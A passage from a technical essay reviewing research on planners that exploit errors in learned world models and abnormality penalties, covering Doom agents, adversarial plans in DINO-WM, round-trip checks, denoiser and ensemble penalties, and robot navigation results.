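CSI is also slow. On the hardware that Yoon and colleagues used, it took 267 seconds to score 10,000 images, compared with 1.8 seconds for outlier exposure. At that speed, CSI would take about four minutes to score one predicted image for each of CEM's 9,000 candidates, and longer to score the many predicted states in each plan. A designer might have to use outlier exposure during the search and CSI only to check the resulting plan.

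## Planning in a learned world model when the predicted future looks normal

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game. In the scene, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They first recorded an agent moving at random, then trained a world model on the recordings to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player dies in it. A search algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to make it survive longer inside the model.

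The controller found ways to survive that don't exist in the real game. In some simulated games, it moved so that the monsters never fired, and it could extinguish a fireball that was starting to form by moving in a certain way. The model only approximated the game, and the controller's access to the model's internal state made the errors easier to exploit.

To make this harder, Ha and Schmidhuber varied the amount of randomness in the model's predictions, using a setting called the temperature.

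| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. Search only partly explains this. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so almost any controller would have scored well in the simulated game. Higher temperatures added randomness that made exploits less reliable, but at 1.30 the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less.

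This agent had no detector, and a detector that scored each predicted frame would probably not have stopped it, because a room in which no monster has fired yet is normal in the game. The abnormality is that the monsters never fire, which can't be seen in a single frame.

The kitchen robot has the same problem. Let s be the state that a plan really leads to and ŝ the state that the world model predicts. Then

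A(ŝ) = A(s) + [A(ŝ) − A(s)].

If the detector is perfect, A(s) is the true abnormality. The planner minimises A(ŝ), which differs from A(s) by the term in brackets. This term comes entirely from the world model, but it has the same effect as a detector's error in the optimiser's curse, so a stronger search tends to pick plans for which the term is very negative. The falling stack of thirty plates is an example.

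### Why wrong predictions look normal

A world model's predictions can look normal even when they are wrong, so a detector may not flag them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the training data did not show the car entering one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it and reappeared in a safe place.

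A model that has learned to produce familiar images tends to produce them even from an unfamiliar state and action. Seo and colleagues conclude that scoring only the predicted state gives false confidence. They instead score each step by how much an ensemble of models disagrees when predicting the next state from the current state and action. For the robot, this would mean checking whether the recordings contain anything like placing a thirtieth plate on a stack, rather than whether the predicted standing stack looks normal.

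### Searches that lose problems they had solved

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often a planner chooses a plan that works only in the model. Its main example is DINO-WM, a world model that turns camera images into lists of features and predicts how the features change. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door from one room to another, and its goal is given as an image. The planner looks for actions that give a small distance between the features predicted for the end of the plan and the features of the goal image. It would use an abnormality score in the same way, by looking for actions whose predicted outcome scores low.

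In each of 30 rounds, the planner, which used the cross-entropy method (CEM), sampled 300 action sequences and kept the 30 best. Each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicted one state per block. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the plan in the simulator from the original starting state to see whether further search improved it.

The share of the 148 Wall problems that the plan solved rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one problem, the plan reached the goal after ten rounds, but the plan after 30 rounds left the agent on the wrong side of the wall, although the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal. With another world model, LeWM, success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

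Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails when executed. To get a planner's adversarial rate, they take the problems it solved after at least one round of search and compute the fraction that its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems after at least one round, but its final plan failed 64 of those, a rate of 52%. Many of the 122 must have been solved only for part of the search, since no more than 56% of the 148 were solved after any single round. In all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working one, so the losses were not just random variation between rounds.

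They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including MPPI, a planner that averages its sampled plans and gives more weight to those that score better. Seven combinations had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six were at 8% or less. Two of those six had rates of zero, but they had solved only 46 and 50 problems, so their true rates could be as high as about 6%.

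Restricting every action to the range found in the training data lowered the rate to 37% on Wall. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the planned actions had been outside that range before the restriction. The failing plans on Cube consisted of ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicted.

### Scoring the predicted states

Tian and colleagues also tested whether any score could identify the failing plans. For problems that CEM had solved after some round, they examined the plans from later rounds, each of which either still worked or had become adversarial. The table gives each score's AUROC for distinguishing working plans from adversarial ones.

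| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other OOD scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores depend only on the prediction, and nearest-neighbour distance did slightly worse than chance. The predicted end states of nearly all failing plans were normal, but the real outcomes differed from them. On Wall, the predicted end state of every failing plan but one was as close to the training data as a real frame would be, and on Cube this held for 95% of failing plans. Even a perfect detector would have given those predictions low scores, so detector error does not explain the result.

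The search that produced these plans minimised only the distance to the goal. If it had also minimised the OOD score, it would have directly favoured plans with normal-looking predictions, so the test probably overstates how well the scores work. The scores may still be useful when a model's predictions drift visibly away from its training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added such a score to planning with DINO-WM and reported that it made better use of limited training data.

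### Mislabelled positions in the Wall data

DINO-WM's high rate on Wall came from a mistake in its training data, which stores the agent's position alongside each camera frame. In the frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both relationships, and its error on held-out data looked normal because that data contains the same mistake. It therefore predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

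Tian and colleagues corrected the positions using the simulator and trained the model a little further on them. CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and its success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. On a set of 50 problems, the same extra training raised success to only 0.42 with the original positions, compared with 0.84 with the corrected ones, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

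The 68% rate for MPPI on Wall comes from the same model, so it may overstate how often good world models fail. But Tian and colleagues report no such mistake behind the 47% rate on Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to reach a target, or the 16% rate on Cube. The Wall case also shows that an ordinary validation test can miss an error that a planner finds within 30 rounds. After a repair to the TwoRoom model, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

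### The round-trip check

A classifier receives only an image, but a planner has both a predicted outcome and the actions that are supposed to produce it. Tian and colleagues use this to check whether the two fit together. Their method, the round-trip check, works as follows:

1. From pairs of consecutive states in the world model's training data, a small network g learns to estimate the sum of the five actions that led from one state to the next.
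2. During planning, the world model predicts the states for each candidate plan as usual.
3. The network g estimates the sum of actions for each pair of consecutive predicted states.
4. The planner compares these estimates with the actions in the plan and adds a penalty for any mismatch.

Write ẑ_t for the predicted states and S_t for the sum of the planned actions in block t. For a plan of five blocks, the mismatch is

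r = (1/5) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − S_t‖².

The planner minimises the predicted cost plus a multiple of the penalty r. In each round, it rescales r so that the penalty and the predicted cost vary by similar amounts across the candidates. Suppose a block contains five moves to the right that add up to 6, but the model predicts a shift that took a total of only 3 in the training data. Then g returns 3, and the squared difference is 9. If the planned moves added up to 3 and the predicted shift were the same, there would be no mismatch.

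The network estimates the sum of the actions because the two states do not determine the individual actions. An agent that goes two steps right and one step left ends up in the same place as one that takes the left step first. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover each action did no better than guessing the average, while the network that estimated the sum explained 96% of the variance.

With the check, CEM's final plan solved 76% of the Wall problems instead of 39%, close to the 82% solved using the model with corrected positions. Stopping the search early could not match this, since CEM's best round solved only 56%. Using three times as many candidates per round solved 45%, and penalizing disagreement among five world models solved 61%. A version of the check that compared individual actions, as the earlier method ACID does, solved 64%. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning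 time.

The next table gives the results for all thirteen combinations, without replanning.

| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
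| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

All seven planners with high rates improved, and five of the gains were statistically significant. None of the planners with low rates improved significantly, and most did worse, so Tian and colleagues recommend not using the check on them. The gain on Reacher was small, probably because the check assumes that the actions in a block add up to a definite change in the state, and the torques on a jointed arm don't combine so simply.

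Whether the check works also depends on the kind of error the model makes. It penalises a plan if the model predicts a change that does not fit the actions, as happened on Wall. If the robot plans to put a thirtieth plate on the stack and the model wrongly predicts that the stack will stand, the check would probably let the plan through, because the predicted movement of the arm and the plate fits the commands.

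### Replanning and observed errors

Robots usually execute part of a plan, take a new image and plan again. With the usual replanning procedure for each task, CEM without the check solved 88% of the problems on Wall, 70% on Cube and 85% on TwoRoom. Part of the improvement on Wall comes from stopping each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. The first plan solved 54% of the Wall problems, and a second brought the total to 88%. With replanning, the check still raised success on Cube to 81%, but it made little difference on Wall (89%) or TwoRoom (87%).

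Replanning helps in these tasks because a failed plan does no lasting damage. If the agent ends up in the wrong room or puts the cube in the wrong place, it can try again. Replanning could not undo the damage if a robot dropped thirty plates. Tian and colleagues show that these plans miss their goals, but not that they cause harm, and they tested only in simulation.

A robot can use a new image to measure the error in its last prediction as well as to replan. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this error to make a robot more cautious. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, the signal that Seo and colleagues rely on, stayed low there. In the drive they describe, the car hit an obstacle under each of the existing safety methods they compared.

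Cao and Bansal's method measures the distance between the predicted state and the one inferred from the camera at every step. It uses these distances to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the next action by the most dangerous state within that radius. When the car entered the slippery zone, its prediction errors grew, the radius widened, and the method steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not on how often collisions occur. The method also needs prediction errors to grow before a failure, as they do when a car slides too far before hitting something. A stack of plates may behave exactly as predicted until it falls, so the radius would not widen in time.

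### Retraining the world model

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried to train world models that are harder to exploit in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which studies planners that use gradient descent. They measured the difference between a plan's true distance from the goal and the distance the model predicted. On PointMaze with DINO-WM, this difference grew as gradient descent continued, but it was almost zero with CEM. They suggested that CEM's sampling makes it more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans for CEM with this model and task, but their results on Wall show that CEM is not as robust on every task.

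The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on the planner's own mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator and added the real outcomes to the training data. They call this online world modelling. Their other method, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator. It applies adversarial training to each recorded step from a state z to a state z′ under an action a, with small changes to both z and a. The training minimises the average of

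max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

over the recorded steps, where the maximum is over all changes δ_z and δ_a within fixed limits. In practice, a single gradient step finds the changes approximately.

The target is still the recorded state z′, even though a slightly different action would lead to a slightly different state. The method therefore adds no new information about the task. It mainly stops small changes in the inputs from causing large changes in the prediction, which removes many of the false low points where gradient descent can get stuck. The table gives the percentage of 50 problems that each planner solved with replanning.

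| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After online world modelling | After adversarial world modelling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training helped on every task, and gradient descent then matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. Surprisingly, online world modelling improved success only on PointMaze and did not shrink the gap between predicted and true distance, even though it trained the model on the real outcomes of the planner's plans. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data is not enough by itself, and that the shape of the objective matters more.

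The comparison on Wall needs some caution because Agrawal and colleagues used the released DINO-WM data, and Tian and colleagues later found wrong positions in the Wall data. These errors may have affected all four Wall results. Replanning could also hide some failures of single searches, as it did for CEM.

Retraining can instead teach a model to compare recorded actions with alternatives. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that this made the planning cost match real outcomes more closely and improved planning with LeWM.

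### Plausible videos and poor decisions

Some world models predict a full video of what an action would do. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model deserves more trust when its videos look real, much as a designer might trust a plan more when its predicted states look normal. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. One model produced a sharp video of the tip reaching the target, but the arm missed when it carried out the action. Another model produced a video with a blurred, ghostly arm, yet the planner using it chose the best action available.

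A larger test used a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table. It measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen action was than the best one, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. Each decision was also scored by PSNR, a standard measure of how closely a generated video matches real footage pixel by pixel. The 22% of decisions with the highest PSNR had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

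Among decisions made with the same trained model, PSNR had almost no correlation with regret (−0.03), so good videos did not in themselves make decisions worse. The difference between 0.49 and 0.26 probably comes from pooling many models. Another measure, FVD, compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones, which makes it closer to an abnormality score. The standard model's videos were much more realistic by FVD than those from Kim and colleagues' method, but the standard model's regret was 3.1 times as high. Neither measure is an anomaly detector, so these results only indirectly support the case against scoring predicted states.

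Their method tests whether the training data supports a decision, using a number that they call a certificate. For each alternative action b, the certificate is

(predicted value of the planner's choice − predicted value of b) − ε ‖α_b − α_π‖.

Here ε is the model's typical error in predicting values, estimated on held-out recordings. The weights α_b and α_π measure how much more often b and the planner's choice would occur under their own policies than in the recordings. An action that makes up 1% of the recordings gets a weight of 100 if the planner always takes it. The subtracted term is large when the model is inaccurate or the recordings contain few examples of the actions. A decision passes if no well-covered alternative brings the certificate below a small negative tolerance.

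The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The certificate uses the model's measured errors and the frequency of the actions, whereas PSNR depends on how the predicted video looks. Seo and colleagues similarly score the step rather than the predicted state.

Kim and colleagues also varied how often the training recordings departed from a default action. When 5% of the recordings did, raising the number of candidate actions from 16 to 128 lowered the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, the model had very little data on other actions, and the same increase left regret almost unchanged, at 0.75 and 0.77.

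In the 0.5% case, 300 extra recordings of the missing actions lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Recording the action that the model ranked best in each scene, which resembles online world modelling, lowered it to 0.34. Recording the actions about which the model was most uncertain lowered it to 0.38, no better than collecting more recordings of the original kind.

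## Adding a novelty penalty to the planner's objective

Another remedy is to keep the world model unchanged and add a novelty penalty, which is an abnormality score multiplied by a weight λ, to the task cost. Designers usually do this to keep the planner away from unfamiliar plans, where a world model makes larger errors, whereas the kitchen robot's designer wants a normal kitchen for its own sake. But both planners minimise task cost plus λ times a learned score, so experiments with novelty penalties are the closest existing tests of an agent that minimises abnormality.

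### Planning for a chemical reactor

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) planned the operation of a simulated chemical reactor in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. Three valves control the reactor's two feeds and an output stream. The task was to raise the product rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour as fast as possible while keeping the pressure below a shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa. They recorded about 500,000 steps of a conventional controller running the plant and trained a network to predict the plant's next measurements. The planner started from that controller's settings and used gradient descent to choose 900 valve settings covering the next 30 hours.

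After 10,000 rounds of gradient descent, the plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The simulated plant did not respond as the model had predicted, and the pressure exceeded the limit. With a novelty penalty in the objective, the plant followed the prediction closely and reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than with the conventional controller. Since the process has only three controls and the model had plenty of data, Boney and colleagues concluded that planners need such a penalty even in favourable conditions.

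### A penalty from a denoiser

The penalty comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network g that receives recorded data with Gaussian noise added and learns to recover the original. For the reactor, each input x was a window of five successive steps, with ten measurements and three valve settings per step. The penalty therefore depends on actions and changes over time as well as states.

Ideally the planner would minimise A(x) = −log p(x), where p is the density of the training data. A planner that uses gradient descent needs only the slope of A, and the denoiser supplies it. If the noise has variance σ², the best possible denoiser is

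g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x),

where p is now the density of the data after the noise is added. In other words, the best guess at the original lies uphill from the noisy point, towards denser data. Rearranging gives

∇A(x) = −(g(x) − x)/σ².

The planner can therefore lower A by moving each window of the plan in the direction g(x) − x, without ever computing a density.

Boney and colleagues used the denoising error, ‖g(x) − x‖², as the penalty. The derivation requires the planner to treat g(x) as a fixed target when it computes the gradient of this error, so each step moves x towards g(x). This technique, called stopping the gradient, brought no benefit in their experiments, so they backpropagated through g as well.

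They then tested the penalty on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motorised joints that scores higher the faster it runs forward. The world model was an ensemble of networks trained on 300 episodes. With CEM as the planner, the average return was 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it. Gradient descent failed completely without the penalty, because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states, but reached 12,796 with it.

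The result is clearer for gradient descent than for CEM. Returns varied by about 3,000 points in either direction across three trained models with five episodes each, which is more than CEM's gain of 2,012. On Cartpole, where a single motor moves a cart to balance a pole, the planner had not been exploiting the model even without the penalty, and adding it made no noticeable difference.

The penalty can also limit how well an agent learns from scratch. On Half-cheetah, the agent learned to run within a few episodes, but its performance stopped improving after about ten and never reached the level that the unpenalised method achieved after 300 episodes. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration, since the penalty also discourages unfamiliar plans that would work better.

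### Can the planner exploit the penalty?

Boney and colleagues added the penalty network to stop the planner from exploiting the world model, but they note that the planner could exploit weaknesses in the penalty network instead. They argue that this will not happen with a denoiser because, unlike most density models, it directly models the gradient of the log-density.

This reply has some merit, because a model can estimate the density accurately and still get its slope badly wrong. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 that repeats every 0.01 units has slopes of up to 6.3, and gradient descent would get stuck in one of its dips. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for learning the slope directly. Training a denoiser reduces the error in the slope, which is what gradient descent uses.

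But training does this only near the recorded data, because that is where the noisy examples lie. For the reactor, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03 in scaled units. For a plan far from every recording, the slope is whatever the network happens to extrapolate. The reply also concerns a planner that moves in the direction g(x) − x, whereas the planners in the experiments minimised the squared length of g(x) − x, which can lead to a different result.

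### A plate halfway to the cupboard

An invented example, which comes from neither Boney's paper nor its follow-up, shows how they differ. Suppose x is the position of a plate, and the recordings always show it either in the cupboard, at +3, or on the table, at −3, equally often. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 turns the data into an equal mixture of two unit Gaussians, centred on +3 and −3. The best denoiser for this mixture works out as

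g(x) = 3 tanh(3x).

For a noisy position near +3, the denoiser returns almost exactly 3. For a noisy position of 0, the plate is equally likely to have come from the table or the cupboard, so the best guess is the average of the two positions, which is 0. The denoiser therefore leaves the plate in mid-air between them, and the denoising error is zero.

| Position x | Density compared with x = 3 | Denoising error | −log density, above its value at 3 |
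|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 times lower | 0 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 33 times lower | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 17 times lower | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 7.4 times lower | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 times lower | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | the same | 0 | 0 |

The error peaks at about x = 0.59. A planner that starts between 0 and this peak and moves to reduce the error will bring the plate to 0, the least likely position between the two Gaussians. If it follows the denoiser's direction from the same start, it moves the plate away from 0 and into the cupboard.

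The reason lies in the gradient that runs through g. Descending the error changes x in proportion to

(g(x) − x)(1 − g′(x)),

where g′ is the slope of g. When g′ is below 1, this has the same sign as g(x) − x, and both rules agree. At 0, however, g′ is 9, because a small shift to one side makes that side a much better guess. The sign is then reversed, and it stays reversed for all |x| below 0.59. Stopping the gradient removes the second factor and so prevents the mistake.

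The novelty penalty does not help the cross-entropy method (CEM) when the detector scores an abnormal state as normal. CEM compares penalty values without computing gradients, and a plate in mid-air gets the same value as a plate in the cupboard. If letting go of the plate halfway lowers the task cost, the planner will do it however large the penalty weight λ is.

A better network would not remove this miss. Any continuous denoiser that works near both positions moves x up when x is slightly below +3 and down when x is slightly above −3. Somewhere between −3 and +3, it must therefore leave x unchanged, which gives zero error. In more dimensions, the slope of a smooth density is zero at a saddle point between two peaks, so the best denoiser has zero error there too.

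It is less clear how often planners reach such points. In the reactor, the planner started from a sequence of settings that the conventional controller had produced, so it probably began on the right side of the peak in the error. That could also explain why stopping the gradient made no difference.

### Replacing the error with an energy

Boney, Kannala and Ilin acknowledged the problem for planners such as CEM in a follow-up, *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019), writing that the denoising error "does not correspond to energy estimation". Energy here means −log p(x) up to a constant, as in the last column of the table. The plate in mid-air has an energy 3.8 units higher than the plate in the cupboard, but both have the same denoising error.

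Their new penalty network outputs an energy E directly. For each recorded x and its noisy copy y, training minimises

‖x − y + σ² ∇E(y)‖².

The slope of E then leads from the noisy point back towards the original, as the denoiser does, and the network also provides a value that CEM can compare. With the same ensemble as before, planning with E as the penalty achieved a return of 13,052 on Half-cheetah, compared with 12,967 for the denoising error. This difference is negligible beside the variation between runs, so the flaw in the denoising error did no measurable harm on this task. The penalties again did not improve planning on Cartpole or on two tasks with a robot arm.

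Using the energy does not settle the original objection, because training constrains the energy's slope near the data, while CEM compares its values. The difference between two values depends on the slope all along a path between them. If the network's slope is wrong by 0.5 across a gap of 6 units without data, the energy on one side can be 3 units too low relative to the other. In the plate example, an error of that size would make one normal position look nearly as abnormal as the point in mid-air.

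### Reconstruction error as a cost

Jing and Boularias built a planner whose objective is almost exactly the kitchen robot's. A variational autoencoder (an autoencoder whose short code follows a roughly Gaussian distribution) learns to reconstruct the states in the world model's training data. CEM then minimises

L = L_goal + w Σ L_rec,

where L_goal is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, and L_rec is the reconstruction error of each predicted state along the way.

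They tested it in simulation on three tasks: pushing a pile of small particles, pushing a rope and moving a cloth. They deliberately kept the training sets small so the world model would be imperfect. The table shows how far the final arrangement was from the goal, averaged over five scenes per task, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
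| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Eleven of the twelve penalised results are better than the result with no penalty. Jing and Boularias report gains of 7% on particles, 27% on rope and 42% on cloth in their main comparison. However, these figures use the best weight for each task, chosen on the same scenes used to measure the gains. With only five scenes, the differences between weights may be mostly due to chance. On cloth, for example, the distance falls to 5.4, rises to 8.2 and falls again to 6.1 as the weight increases.

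On rope, the benefit shrinks steadily once the weight passes 0.125. Jing and Boularias suggest that a large penalty outweighs the goal. The benefit could also shrink because the planner exploits the autoencoder, since a larger weight increases the reward for finding states with falsely low errors. The sweep cannot distinguish these explanations, and Jing and Boularias did not test whether CEM exploited the autoencoder. They did find that predicted images looked more like the real outcomes with the penalty, which suggests that any exploitation was not severe in those examples.

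The penalty also scores only the predicted states. Tian and colleagues point out that the planner has already optimised these predictions to look successful, whether or not the plan would work.

### Penalising disagreement

A different kind of penalty uses an ensemble of world models. The usual reason, given in the survey *World Models* (2026), is that a single network tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Two well-known methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use such penalties in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the predicted reward at each step. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a large penalty when the models disagree by more than a set threshold.

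A penalty of this kind comes with a guarantee if it is large enough. Let c(x) be the true cost of a plan x, ĉ(x) the cost that the model predicts and μ(x) the penalty. If |c(x) − ĉ(x)| ≤ μ(x) for every plan, then

c(x) ≤ ĉ(x) + μ(x).

The planner minimises the right-hand side, so the true cost of its plan is never higher than the number it minimised, though the plan may be too cautious. This guarantee fails when μ is smaller than the model's error on the plan, and a strong search tends to find such plans.

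Suh and colleagues show that ensembles still allow such plans. When they fitted two networks to a few points on a curve, the disagreement between the networks was low in some places well away from the data. Two fitted curves that drift apart in one place may cross in another, and where they cross their disagreement is zero even if both are wrong.

Suh and colleagues then tested how these false minima affect planners. On a cart-pole task with 60 steps, gradient descent on an ensemble penalty found worse plans than CEM, although CEM took much longer to converge. They think that gradient descent got stuck in false minima and that CEM escaped them by sampling randomly. In another task, the planner controlled an image by choosing a second image of 32 × 32 pixels at every step. Gradient descent on the ensemble penalty again got stuck and produced unrealistic images that led to poor results when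 executed. CEM also did badly, because it could not search so many variables effectively.

Suh and colleagues' own method uses distance to the data. It smooths the distance so that every recorded point contributes, and the negative of the smoothed distance is equivalent to the log-density of the data with noise added. The planner starts with a lot of smoothing and gradually reduces it. In the plate example, noise with a standard deviation above 3 merges the two Gaussians into one peak at 0, so the planner would at first move the plate to mid-air. Once the standard deviation falls below 3, the peak splits in two, and the planner moves the plate towards one of the recorded positions. Suh and colleagues prove that if the planner minimises only the exact smoothed distance, gradient descent from almost any start ends at a recorded point as the smoothing disappears.

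Distance from the recorded data also limits how wrong a world model can be. If the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, its error on any plan is at most its error at the nearest recorded point plus L times the distance to that point. The designer can estimate L from the data, but the estimate is uncertain without further knowledge of the system.

Computing the exact distance requires a pass through all the recordings at every step, so Suh and colleagues trained a network to estimate its slope. The guarantee no longer holds, because the network can be wrong. On the image task, however, plans made with the network stayed close to the training images and worked when executed. The method also scored higher than MOPO on seven of nine sets of recordings from a standard benchmark of simulated walking and running. Simply imitating the recordings beat MOPO on five. These scores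 do not show whether MOPO's agents had exploited gaps in the ensemble or had become too cautious.

### Anti-exploration and likelihood weights

Reinforcement learning agents often receive a bonus for visiting novel states, which encourages them to explore. Anti-exploration penalises novelty instead. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) extends this idea to agents that learn inside a world model. Its method, MoMo, penalises novelty and cuts off any simulated episode that strays too far from the data. It does not need a large ensemble. This is useful because the size of an ensemble's disagreement varies greatly between tasks, so a weight that works for one task may fail for a similar one. MoMo with a world model did better than earlier methods on most of the recordings tested.

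Cutting off an episode prevents an agent from buying its way out of a penalty. In a weighted sum, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh any finite abnormality score, and a model's most serious errors often take the form of very large predicted rewards. Kumar, Iba and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, address this by multiplying. Their planner, which controls a robot hand with several fingers, gives a plan the score

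s = Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ exp(ℓₜ/T),

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ℓₜ is the estimated log-likelihood of that step. The discount γ reduces the weight of later steps, and T sets how strongly the likelihood counts. A step with a very low likelihood adds almost nothing to the score, whatever reward the model predicts for it.

Kumar and colleagues tried several likelihoods and got the best results from the probability of the action given the states before and after it. This likelihood resembles the round-trip check, since both test whether the action could have produced the predicted change. Their planner also searches less extensively than CEM. It draws a batch of plans from the world model, which was trained on recordings, and picks the best, so it has fewer chances to find a plan with a falsely high likelihood.

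### A penalty that increased collisions

*Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper (Wang, 2026), reports a case in which an uncertainty penalty seems to have made a robot less safe. The simulated robot has to cross a ten-by-ten-metre arena to reach a goal while avoiding eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses them with lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object in each of 32 directions. At each step, the planner draws 50 candidate plans and picks the one that minimises the distance to the goal plus λ times a risk score. The table shows the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

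| Risk score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26 | 4 | 1 |

The increase from 26% to 34% could be due to chance. If the episodes were independent samples and the penalty had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles for every risk score, which should make the comparison more precise, but the paper's significance test compares the disagreement penalty with the collision predictor rather than with using no penalty. The same rough calculation makes it unlikely that the penalty reduced collisions by more than about one percentage point.

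This would be a serious failure, but the planner would not be exploiting a detector's errors. Disagreement measures how hard the next state is to predict, and a state can be easy to predict and still be dangerous, as with the pan handle within a child's reach. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was −0.06, because the models could predict an obstacle's movement well once the robot had seen it. The penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, as intended, but some of them were next to obstacles.

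The planner also considered only 50 candidates per step, which gave it little chance to find rare errors in the ensemble. If it was exploiting such errors, collisions should increase with the number of candidates, but the comparison held that number fixed, so it could not test this.

The scores that worked measure danger directly. One is the smallest lidar distance, for which the planner calculates how close each candidate plan would bring the robot to the obstacles it can currently see. The designer has to know in advance that collisions are the problem, whereas minimising abnormality was attractive because nobody would have to list the dangers. Wang also limits the claim to settings where the robot cannot observe everything that matters and the cost jumps suddenly, as it does in a collision. According to the paper, uncertainty penalties work better when the robot can observe the full state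 and the dynamics are smooth.

### Searching against a learned penalty

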